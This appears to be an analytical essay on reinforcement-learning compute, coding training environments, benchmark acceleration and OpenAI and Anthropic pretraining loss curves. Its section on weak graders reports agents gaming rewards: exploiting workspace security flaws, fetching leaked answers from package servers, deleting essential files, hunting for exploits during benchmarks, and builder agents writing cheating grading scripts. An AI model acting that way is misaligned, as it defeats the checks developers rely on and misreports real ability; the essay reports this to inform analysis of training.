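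How DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash compares with Anthropic's Opus 5 depends on the benchmark. It scored slightly higher on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 90.6% to 89.1%, but much lower on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has more scientific tasks, 31.2% to 51.8%. DeepSeek attributes the gap with much larger models to tasks that require expert knowledge, which a model presumably gets mostly from pretraining. But size alone doesn't explain the scores, since V4-Pro has nearly three times as many parameters as V4.1-Flash and scored only 12.4% on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

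### The supply and price of environments

Published collections of coding tasks grew quickly in early 2026. DeepSeek-V3.2 had used 24,667 tasks. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese developer Z.ai, reports more than 10,000 environments in nine programming languages. Chen and colleagues built 807,693 environments from about 52,000 repositories. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba, describes about 800,000 tasks created by a process that included planting new bugs.

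GitHub has a limited supply of past code changes suitable for training environments. Chen and colleagues collected about 33.3 million pull requests from 2021 to 2025, filtered them to about a million good candidates, and turned most of those into environments. Kourabi and Patel describe another project that kept 21,336 tasks out of 450,000 pull requests. They believe companies are buying defunct startups partly for their private code, which can supply tasks that no other developer has.

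Even 800,000 tasks may be too few for reinforcement learning to match pretraining compute. In the earlier illustration, that took 375 million rollouts, or about 460 in each of the 807,693 environments. For Composer 2, Cursor never trained on the same prompt twice. A developer who followed that rule with eight rollouts per prompt would need about 47 million prompts, or 4.7 million if each rollout were ten times as long.

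Environment prices vary widely. The OpenSWE collection in *daVinci-Env* cost more than $891,000 to build, or about $20 for each of its 45,320 environments and $70 per repository. That per-repository cost may be close to the threshold of roughly $40 that He and colleagues estimated. Environments that imitate commercial software cost far more. Kourabi and Patel put a copy of a website such as DoorDash at about $20,000 and say OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. They count more than 35 companies selling environments, with coding environments in the greatest demand.

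A developer can reuse an environment for later models, but its value falls as models improve. Cursor found that Composer 2.5 began to solve most of its training problems during the run, so the company selected and created harder ones as training continued. Problems can also be too hard. DeepSeek kept a synthetic task for V3.2 only if the model had solved it at least once in 100 attempts. In OpenSWE, filtering environments by difficulty made training more efficient than using all of them.

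### Slow rollouts

Long coding tasks can leave chips idle while the slowest rollouts finish. DeepSeek now keeps a fixed number of rollouts in progress and interrupts the unfinished ones when enough have finished for an update. These then resume from the token where they stopped, using the new parameters. Kourabi and Patel report that this kind of system can double the number of updates in a given time.

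With this method, early batches contain too many short attempts, because those finish first, and long attempts include tokens from several versions of the model. DeepSeek discards some of the early short attempts and ignores tokens from versions that are too old.

Each rollout also needs a working computer environment. DeepSeek's training for V4.1 required millions of these environments running at once, and the company redesigned its system to fit more than 2,500 on a machine instead of about 1,000. Cursor ran hundreds of thousands per cluster and could start more than 500 a second. Most of this work runs on CPUs, so training FLOP counts exclude it even when it limits how fast training runs.

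Longer rollouts also make it harder to learn from the final score. In Cursor's example, a model calls a tool that doesn't exist, then makes hundreds of valid calls and succeeds, so the mistake barely affects the reward. For Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and calculated what the model would probably have done with the hint. It then trained the model to do the same without the hint. This corrects the model more precisely without a more detailed grader, and partly offsets the low information per token that Ord described.

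### Weak graders and the models that exploit them

A model trained with RL learns whatever the grader rewards, including ways of passing without doing the task. Cursor's Composer 2.5 sometimes did this using technical skills other than the one Cursor was trying to teach. In one task, it worked out the format of a leftover type-checking file to recover the signature of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a missing programming interface.

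Some of DeepSeek's agents exploited newly disclosed security flaws in their workspaces, and others retrieved leaked answers from servers that distribute software packages. Agents also crashed their workspaces by deleting essential files. DeepSeek restricted their access to the network and the operating system, and treated a crash as a failed attempt. During its benchmark tests, it removed the repositories' histories and blocked internet access, but it still saw models looking for exploits.

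The graders can be wrong. Chen and colleagues found vague task descriptions and tests that didn't match them, so a correct solution could fail and an incorrect one could pass. Their automated judge of task quality agreed with human labels 78.7% of the time, so it can't catch every bad task.

These failures make RL compute less productive, and tricks that work across many environments can also inflate benchmark scores. Developers found the examples above by monitoring rollouts for such tricks, but any they missed would still affect the scores.

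### Whether models can build their own environments

The case for environments as the main bottleneck is fairly strong. DeepSeek attributes its recent post-training gains to them, and He et al. found that new environments improved a coding agent more than extra rollouts did. If so, more chips would add little unless the developer also had new, harder tasks.

Models now do much of the work of building coding environments. DeepSeek trains its models to create tasks, rewarding them for tasks that are difficult and free of serious flaws. One agent chooses a starting point in a repository and designs the task, a second builds the workspace and tests, several others attempt the task, and an inspector looks for errors and ways to cheat. If the inspector finds a problem, a repair agent fixes the task and sends it through again. For Grok 4.5, Cursor's engineers specified a problem and how to check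 a solution, then large groups of agents built and tested the environment. Cursor says that some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build.

Automation makes environments cheaper to build, but the extra attempts, inspections and repairs use compute before the main training rollouts begin, so the narrow definition of RL compute leaves it out. Cursor named compute as its bottleneck when it announced its partnership with SpaceX, even though it had plenty of real coding sessions to make tasks from. As agents take over construction, shortages of environments increasingly result from shortages of compute and of reliable ways to check answers.

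Checking is still difficult to automate. The building agents also look for shortcuts. When Chen and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 as a builder, 85.0% of its grading scripts distinguished the buggy code from the repaired code, but only 77.8% did so without cheating. DeepSeek says its models are far from perfect at constructing tasks. In the examples from Grok 4.5, people still decide what should count as a solution.

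This matters more for research engineering than for ordinary bug fixing. Kourabi and Patel point out that a developer can run a coding task 64 times at trivial cost, while a single biology experiment may take hours and cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. Machine-learning experiments fall in between. A test suite can check in minutes whether training code runs, but finding out whether a new method improves a model requires a training run, so eight attempts require eight runs. Environments for that kind of work would use chips that are also needed to train the model learning from them.

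## Benchmark trends since 2024 and the return on reinforcement-learning compute

Scores on AI benchmarks began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, around the time developers started to scale up reinforcement learning (RL). But Toby Ord has argued, from OpenAI's own charts, that RL compute produces little improvement for the amount used. Both can be true, because RL started so small that developers could multiply it many times while barely changing their total training compute. If this explains the fast gains, progress should have slowed once RL took up a large share of the total, but there was no sign of a slowdown in the scores by November 2026.

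### Reading slopes off OpenAI's charts

When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it published two graphs of the model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. One plots accuracy against RL compute, and the other against inference compute, which the finished model uses to answer. Both graphs show compute on a logarithmic scale covering a factor of about 100, and the points on each lie close to a straight line.

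In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compared how accuracy rises with inference compute and with RL compute. Increasing inference compute 100-fold raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while increasing RL compute 100-fold raised it from about 33% to 66%. The gain from RL was roughly half as large, so RL compute needs about twice as many tenfold increases to produce the same gain. By this rule, a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute does as much as a 100-fold increase in inference compute, and a tenfold increase in RL compute does about as much as a threefold increase in inference compute.

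OpenAI published a longer RL curve when it launched o3 in April 2025. AIME accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% over three tenfold increases in RL compute for o1 and one more for o3, a slope close to that of the earlier o1 graph. Going from 20% to 80% would take about 4,300 times the RL compute at the o1 graph's slope and about 7,400 times at the o3 graph's, so the figure of 10,000 is rounded up generously.

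Ord also checked the rule by comparing finished models. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL compute as o1, and o3 needs about a third as many tokens to reach a given score. GPT-5 has a similar advantage over o3 on the software benchmark SWE-bench and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Ord says a tenfold increase in RL compute would fit the rule here too, but OpenAI had not disclosed the real increase, so this comparison can't test the rule.

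### How the estimate reaches a millionfold

Ord then estimates how much RL would match one step in the GPT series. He calls this three-part estimate an educated guess.

1. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times the pretraining compute of the one before.
2. Two studies from 2021 and 2023, the earlier one on board games, suggest that matching a hundredfold increase in training compute takes about 1,000 times the inference compute.
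3. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, so 1,000 times the inference becomes 1,000,000 times the RL.

Small errors in the slopes change the estimate a lot, because the exponent depends on the ratio of the slopes. The slopes Ord read give about 280,000 from the o1 graph and 640,000 from the o3 graph if their ratio is not rounded to one half. If the RL line were as steep as the inference line, the estimate would be 1,000.

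The other assumptions are no better supported. The exchange rate between training and inference comes from systems that predate reasoning models, which make much better use of long answers. The third part also extrapolates a trend that OpenAI measured over four tenfold increases to six. At the slope of the o3 graph, six tenfold increases would add 93 percentage points, nearly the whole range of AIME, so no model with a realistic starting score could gain that much on the test.

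Ord finds the poor returns unsurprising because RL provides so little information per FLOP, but this only weakly supports a shallow slope unless the inefficiency grows with scale.

### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that on tasks a model can already solve with enough inference, more inference is often a better use of compute than more RL. But it doubts the figure of 10,000, because Ord read the slopes off a small number of points and OpenAI had removed the compute values from the axes. The missing values matter less, because Ord found a version of the o1 graphs marked with relative amounts of compute, which are enough to calculate a slope on a logarithmic scale. The shortage of data is harder to overcome, since both RL curves come from one company and one mathematics competition.

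Better training methods could also change the slope. Epoch AI points to the ScaleRL experiments by Khatri and colleagues, in which the improved recipe climbed more than twice as steeply as GRPO on comparable benchmarks. Those runs used far less compute than o1 or o3, but a doubled slope would cut Ord's millionfold estimate to about a thousandfold. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient in 2024, when it was a small part of training costs, so later models probably got more from the same compute. Developers have also built many more kinds of tasks since then.

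Ord worries that if RL works mainly by teaching models to write longer answers, users will pay for the improvement every time they use the model. The reply's other main point is that the cost of any fixed level of performance falls quickly. On FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, scoring about 27% took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. Given GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that such costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year. At tenfold a year, a job that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

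Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes a later Epoch report which found that prices for a given level of AI performance were falling faster than for any other transformative technology in history. This largely removes the worry that high costs will be permanent. It doesn't change the return on RL, though, and someone who wants the newest model to run a research project today still pays the initial price.

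A more basic difficulty is that RL and inference are not always interchangeable. Epoch AI notes that RL has let models complete tasks, including many in METR's suite, that their predecessors could not complete with any amount of inference. On those tasks, no number of extra tokens equals a tenfold increase in RL.

### Base models, post-training and test settings

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to separate the effect of RL from that of longer reasoning by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different answer lengths and measured how far the older model's score fell below that line. He credited that gap to RL and the rest of the gain to longer reasoning, which used up to about 30 times as many tokens.

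| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The split between RL and inference depends on what counts as an effect of RL. By Ord's account, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* divided the credit about equally. It attributed to RL the whole difference between the older model and the newer one with its reasoning mode off. Even with reasoning off, the newer model wrote out about twice as much working, so part of that difference came from extra inference. Ord's method removes that part, but it attributes the larger share of the gain, which came from longer reasoning, to inference alone. That share also required RL, because the older model had not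 learned to use 30 times as many tokens productively.

Ord also had to assume that the newer Sonnet was built from the older one. Comparisons across several generations are even less certain, and he acknowledges that they mix the effect of RL with that of every other improvement between releases. A new model may have a larger base model, better pretraining data, different fine-tuning and a higher limit on reasoning, and the testers may have changed the prompt or the tools.

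DeepSeek's R1 and V3 allow a cleaner comparison because they share a base model. Epoch AI gives V3 an ECI score of 133.1 and R1 139.7, a rise of 6.6 points within a month. On METR's original task suite, according to Epoch AI, the time horizon rose from 18 minutes to 27, but the uncertainty ranges are wide and overlap. In March 2025 DeepSeek updated V3 without turning it into a reasoning model, and the updated version had an ECI score of 137.1 and a time horizon of 23 minutes. Post-training without long reasoning therefore closed more than half of the gap on both measures. Some of that improvement may still come from RL, if DeepSeek again used R1's outputs as training text.

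### A discount that works once

OpenAI went from o1 to o3 in about four months. In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast that if developers kept increasing RL compute tenfold every few months, it would reach the scale of the largest training runs, perhaps within a year. Its growth would then slow to about fourfold a year, the rate for training compute as a whole, and progress in reasoning models might slow at the same time.

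How soon RL compute would catch up with frontier training compute depended on its starting level, which outsiders could only guess. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than 0.01% as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Epoch AI estimated about 20% for DeepSeek's R1, but DeepSeek's later GPU-hour figure suggests that was too high. If RL compute grew tenfold every four months and the frontier grew fourfold a year, a developer starting at 1% of the frontier would need about ten months to catch up.

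The arithmetic explains why RL was such a bargain in the early period. Suppose that RL uses a fraction r as much compute as pretraining. If a developer multiplies RL by ten and leaves pretraining alone, total training compute grows by a factor of

(1 + 10r) / (1 + r).

| RL as a share of pretraining, before the increase | Growth in total training compute | Time to grow that much at fourfold a year |
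|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times | 3 weeks |
| 10% | 1.8 times | 5 months |
| 100% | 5.5 times | 15 months |
| 1,000% | 9.2 times | 19 months |

When RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL compute adds only 9% to the total. When the two are equal, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord estimated in late 2025 that RL compute had already grown about a millionfold while at most doubling total training compute. Another millionfold increase, starting from equal amounts, would multiply the total by about 500,000. He expected a further tenfold or hundredfold increase in RL compute to bring one or two more jumps in reasoning ability, after which scaling would no longer be cheap.

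The forecast was about right on timing for the developers whose compute is public. xAI's chart at Grok 4's launch in July 2025 suggested that RL compute had already reached parity with pretraining, though Epoch AI later gave a range of 10% to 100%. Cursor had passed parity by early 2026, while DeepSeek was only a little above 10% in December 2025. Ord thought in late 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to parity but had not reached it, which would put them a little behind the forecast.

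### The faster trend since 2024

The possible slowdown in capability is easier to check, because the ECI covers nearly all the leading models. Epoch AI fitted one line to the record-setting non-reasoning models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another to the record-setting reasoning models from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The first line rises by 6 points a year and the second by 14. The second also starts nearly 5 points higher, about nine months of progress at the first line's rate. GPT-4.5, the last model on the first line, scored 5 points less than o1 had two months earlier.

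Results on other measures are mostly similar. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress, then tested how well each curve predicted the results of later models. Progress had sped up on the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, but not on the fourth measure. Across the three that sped up, the best predictions came from fitting separate straight lines to non-reasoning and reasoning models. There was a jump between the two lines, and the line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures, so the data don't establish a sudden break.

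The exception was WeirdML, which asks models to write machine-learning code for unusual datasets. Progress on it followed a single straight line. Of the four measures, WeirdML looks closest to a research engineer's daily work, so this result counts against using the ECI as a guide to research engineering. But WeirdML allows only five submissions and no external tools, conditions that recent RL has not targeted. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which Epoch AI warns may be too little data to detect a change.

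The date of the acceleration is also uncertain. An earlier Epoch AI analysis fitted the scores with two lines that had to meet, and put the change in April 2024, with a 90% range from March 2023 to August 2024. That whole range falls before OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, which would mean that the acceleration began before the models that are supposed to explain it. It is more likely that the early date results from requiring the lines to meet. If scores jumped in September 2024, such lines could fit the jump only by bending earlier.

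Five of the 13 reasoning models that set records are "Pro" versions, which use extra inference compute. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, three points more than the ordinary GPT-5.5 released on the same day. At 14 points a year, three points is more than two months of progress, and OpenAI gained them without training a better base model. The trend in record scores therefore partly reflects changes in how much compute developers used per answer.

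The scores also allow a rough check on whether growth in RL compute can account for the trend. From o1 to o3, a tenfold increase in RL compute came with a rise of 4.4 points, from 142.7 to 147.1. If RL was responsible for the whole rise and kept giving the same return, RL compute would have to grow about 1,500-fold every year to add 14 points a year on its own. Once RL compute could grow only fourfold a year, it would add less than 3 points a year.

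The ECI frontier nevertheless stayed close to its trend line into June 2026. It then did not rise for at least two months, and by mid-August it was about two points below the trend. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, about six points above what the earlier trend implied for that date. If the leading developers had reached parity by early 2026, most of the progress since then must have come from something other than more RL compute at the o1-to-o3 rate of return. Better RL methods and larger base models could both have contributed. If the developers had not reached parity, they still had room to scale RL compute cheaply.

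### One acceleration per developer

Industry-wide trends also combine developers whose progress sped up at different times. In November 2026 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI and Anthropic had each sped up once, by a factor of about two. On this account, OpenAI sped up in 2024, when its models were setting most of the records, so the acceleration of the industry frontier was OpenAI's. Anthropic sped up only in late 2025 and has since overtaken OpenAI. nostalgebraist suggests that the later acceleration may be the same effect of large-scale RL for reasoning, reaching Anthropic a year after OpenAI.

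METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, though Anthropic redacted most of the key parts. Many observers responded to the report by crediting Anthropic's acceleration to AI systems helping with its research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models reduced the estimated speed-up to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

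The public ECI scores support nostalgebraist's claim about the timing of Anthropic's speed-up. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by about 22 points a year until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The size of OpenAI's earlier speed-up is less certain. Epoch AI's list has only a few leading OpenAI models from before o1, and their scores rose by less than three points between March 2023 and May 2024, so the estimate depends heavily on which older models one includes.

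Nostalgebraist's explanation also has a problem. Anthropic's first reasoning model, released in February 2025, scored 7.5 points higher than the Sonnet released four months earlier. Over the next seven months, Anthropic's best score rose by only about 5 points. The faster progress after that could be due to RL only if Anthropic greatly increased its RL in the second half of 2025 or made it work much better. The introduction of reasoning itself would not explain it.

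Pretraining could also account for part of the change. In 2026, Anthropic moved from its Opus models to a family of larger models, Mythos. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph several ways and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by progress about 1.6 times as fast as before, matched the data quite well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a single jump with no later acceleration might fit the public models alone, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

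gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years before a new base model arrived around March 2026. If that is right, larger pretraining runs contributed little to the 10.6-point rise in OpenAI's scores in the year between o1 and GPT-5.2, and the period before March 2026 is the best public case for crediting the later stages of training. However, better data can improve a base model without more compute, and GPT-5.2 may have reasoned for a different length of time than o1.

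### Separating the causes

A simple equation shows why plotting scores against release dates can't settle the matter. Let g be the number of tenfold increases in an input each year and b the points gained from each one. The yearly rise in the ECI is then roughly

b(pretraining) · g(pretraining) + b(RL) · g(RL) + b(inference) · g(inference) + m,

where m is the contribution of better methods and data. The trend supplies one number, 14, for the whole sum. Suppose that RL compute grew about 30-fold a year, or 1.5 tenfold increases. If each were worth 4.4 points, as the o1-to-o3 comparison suggests, RL compute would have contributed about 6.6 of the 14 points. If each were worth one point, it would have contributed 1.5, and the other terms would have to be larger. Both versions give the same straight line.

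Collecting more scores doesn't help much to separate the effects of inputs that grow together, as they did in 2024. Epoch AI notes that developers increased RL, started using more inference and introduced reasoning tokens within a few months of one another. METR (2026) describes the same problem in estimating how much of an acceleration came from AI's help with research, which also requires estimating what other inputs contributed.

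Differences in timing between developers are more useful, because the possible causes coincide across the industry as a whole. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's RL compute, or the return on it, should have risen sharply about a year after OpenAI's. If AI assistance was the main cause, progress should have followed the adoption of coding agents inside each company. If larger base models were the cause, pretraining loss should have fallen at about the same time as benchmark scores rose. Testing any of these predictions requires internal figures for each developer, dated precisely enough to compare with its releases.

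Agreement among the benchmarks is also weaker confirmation than it seems, because the three measures that accelerated rely heavily on mathematics and programming, the main targets of RL. Training on tasks that resemble the tests would raise all three.

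## Loss curves and compute figures published by OpenAI and Anthropic

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published the pretraining losses of their base models, which leading developers had long kept secret. OpenAI's loss barely changed between early 2023 and the end of 2025, yet its models' benchmark scores rose quickly, so most of that rise came from something other than better next-token prediction. In 2026 the loss fell steeply, but the benchmark trend did not steepen to match. Both companies plot loss against time rather than compute, so the curves are better evidence of how much each stage of training contributed than of how efficiently it used compute.

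### OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures in November 2026 as part of a proposal for pacing AI development. Under it, each developer would adopt limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The data cover 13 base models, all measured on the same held-out files from OpenAI's own codebase. Private code is less likely than public code to have leaked into the training text, and predicting it probably uses some of the knowledge a research engineer at OpenAI needs.

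The losses below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), which summarises Pachocki's figures, and from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Anthropic's reply. The last column is the exponential of the loss.

| Model | Released | Base-model loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
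| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 2.46 |
| Model behind OpenAI's 2026 mathematics results | 2026 | about 0.76 | 2.14 |

Small differences in loss compound over a passage because they apply to every token. A fall from 0.904 to 0.76 means the model assigns about 15% more probability to the true next token on average. Over 100 tokens, the better model assigns the real text about 1.8 million times the probability. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 corresponds to a factor of only 1.2 over the same passage.

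Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, except for the larger GPT-4.5. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. The flat stretch supports gw's claim that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled before 2026, at least for predicting code.

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when losses reach about 0.68 to 0.70. Nobody has a method for predicting which capabilities these will be. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, as saying that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

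### The break in early 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two connected straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR, leaving out an unreleased OpenAI model. The first line falls by 0.022 a year. The second begins in February 2026 and falls by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. This ratio depends on the choice of curve, and it ranges from about four to ten across METR's different fits, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

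Progress before 2026 was less steady than a straight line suggests. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a drop that would take more than three and a half years at 0.022 a year. It then fell by only about 0.008 in the two years from GPT-4 to o3. The chart also orders models by release date, which can differ a lot from the order in which OpenAI trained their base models. o3 came out after GPT-4.5 but has a higher loss, so it probably started from an older or smaller base.

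Any forecast therefore depends heavily on the choice of starting point. If the model at 0.76 dates from autumn 2026, loss fell by an average of about 0.042 a year from GPT-4 onwards. It would then fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months at the recent rate, about a year and a half at the average rate since GPT-4, and almost three years at the pre-2026 rate.

### Why the loss began to fall faster

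The simplest explanation is that OpenAI caught up after a long delay. gw points out that the break coincides with Spud, a base model from around March 2026, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming together. On this account, OpenAI accumulated chips and untried improvements during two years of failed scale-ups, and could use them in quick succession once it fixed the problems. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's leading model in November. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so there was time for another run or several overlapping ones.

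A rough calculation suggests that this could be enough. Suppose loss follows a power law in compute, C^(−α). Reducing it from 0.904 to 0.76 then takes (0.904/0.76)^(1/α) times the effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods). That is about 6 times if α is 0.1 and about 32 times if α is 0.05. If frontier training compute grows fourfold a year, two missed years come to 16 times before counting any better methods. The uncertainty is large because part of the loss comes from choices in the code that no model could predict. If that part were 0.4, the required increase would rise from 6 to 29 times for α = 0.1, and from 32 to more than 800 times for α = 0.05.

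AI help with research could also have sped up pretraining, and gw's account doesn't exclude it. Coding agents might have found the bugs that held back earlier runs, or tested more ways of filtering data. There is little public evidence, since METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative about AI's effect at Anthropic. Catching up should produce a burst of progress that fades once OpenAI has used its backlog, while growing help from AI should keep the loss falling as quickly or even faster. Results from a few more base models should start to distinguish the two explanations.

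Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of the test. Recent models train with more emphasis on code, so they could predict OpenAI's codebase better without improving as much at anything else. If models wrote some of the test code, newer models might also predict it well just because they trained on similar output. Mowshowitz doubts that the break is an artefact but notes that OpenAI admits the held-out set is small.

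The strongest evidence against Ord's suspicion comes from open models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, a November 2026 analysis done at the research group Aether, Ivanov measured base models' losses on separate mixes of web pages, code and miscellaneous text, all of it from after the models' training data ended. Losses on the three mixes correlated strongly, so a model that predicted code well usually predicted the other texts well too. OpenAI may have changed its training mix more abruptly than these models' developers did, but an artefact now seems unlikely to explain most of the break.

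Changes in the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, may also distort the chart. OpenAI moved to a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz raises the concern that the chart may not correct for this. A larger vocabulary encodes the same text in fewer tokens, each harder to predict. If the new tokenizer used 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.859 on the old one. There would then have been some progress during the flat stretch after GPT-4, and the contrast with 2026 would be weaker. The tokenizer change would have little effect on comparisons among models released after it.

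Anthropic's data help separate causes specific to OpenAI from those that affected the whole industry. According to Techkoll, METR added in an update that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. METR thinks part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss kept declining before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. This fits gw's account of why OpenAI's break is so sharp. But Anthropic had no comparable slump to recover from, so its smaller acceleration needs another cause.

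### Better data and better models

Better data probably contributes at both companies. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure its past effect by training small models with different combinations of old and new training recipes and text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe (the architecture, optimiser and other settings) and a public text collection. They could then train a 2019 model on 2025 text, or vice versa.

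They could not compare these models by loss on a fixed text, because the models were trained on different text and the test would favour the one whose training text most resembled it. Ord's objection to OpenAI's curve concerns a version of the same problem. They instead used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, and repeated training runs to reduce noise.

At a budget of 1e19 FLOP, six years of better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were mostly independent, since a formula that added them explained 88% of the variation in scores. Multiplying the factors gives a combined gain of about 44, or a little under twofold a year. Data accounts for about two thirds of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

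The early text came from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted. By 2025, collections such as UltraFineWeb drew on scrapes of the whole web and used classifiers trained to recognise text that improves a model. The model recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, with many changes to the optimiser, normalisation and how the network represents word order.

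These proportions may not hold for leading models, which use millions of times as much compute. Patel and Han suggest that small models gain more from careful filtering because they have little capacity to waste, while a large model can learn from a larger, messier dataset. Strict filtering also leaves less text, and repeating that text many times works worse than using a larger dataset of lower average quality. This is a serious drawback for leading developers, who train models on up to 100 times as much text as would minimise training compute so that the models take less compute to run during RL and afterwards.

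Their measure also undervalues some model improvements. A change that keeps training stable on 100,000 chips may not help a run of 1e19 FLOP, but a developer couldn't do the larger run without it. If gw is right that OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up, improvements of this kind could have mattered more to its 2026 losses than the 3.7-fold figure indicates.

The experiment did not test synthetic data, which could matter more now that developers can generate training text with RL-trained models. Through this text, RL can lower a later model's pretraining loss.

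### GPT-4o and o3

The comparison between GPT-4o and o3 is the closest the published figures come to a natural experiment. Their base models have almost the same loss, but o3 went through large-scale RL and scores far higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, as does oaoage.

Both scores come from Anthropic's version of the ECI, often called the AECI. A reference page titled *Epoch AI* describes it as a modified version of Epoch AI's method that covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and warns against comparing its scores directly with the public ones. For the OpenAI models that have both scores, the two versions are fairly close. Epoch AI gives o1 142.7 and o3 147.1, while Anthropic gives them 142.5 and 149. The gap between o1 and o3 is still about 50% larger on Anthropic's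 scale (6.5 points instead of 4.4), so estimates that depend on differences of a few points may be unreliable.

GPT-4o and o1 have the same published loss to three decimal places, which makes a shared base model more likely for that pair. o3's loss is 0.002 lower. It could have started from a later checkpoint of the same base model, after a little more pretraining, or from a different model of similar quality. These losses don't prove that any of the models share a base, because two different networks can reach the same average loss, and oaoage's table doesn't identify which models share one.

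Even if o3 and GPT-4o share a base model, RL would not account for all 22 points, because o3 also uses much more inference compute. OpenAI may also have changed the supervised fine-tuning and the mid-training data. The 22 points would therefore measure the combined effect of every difference between the models other than a lower pretraining loss.

GPT-4.5 makes the comparison more informative because OpenAI improved its base model without turning it into a reasoning model. Its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored 137 against GPT-4o's 127. At that rate, matching o3's score of 149 through pretraining alone would have required loss to fall by about another 0.034, to roughly 0.84. OpenAI's released models did not reach that loss until 2026, whereas o3 reached its score within two months of GPT-4.5's release. RL with long reasoning was clearly the quicker route to a high score at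 that time, and it probably took less compute, given how little RL used when its expansion began.

GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also seem to fit this pattern. Mowshowitz reads their losses as similar, and their public ECI scores are about 21 points apart. But GPT-5.5 had more than a year of improvements in post-training, inference and data, so this pair isolates the effect of RL even less well than GPT-4o and o3 do.

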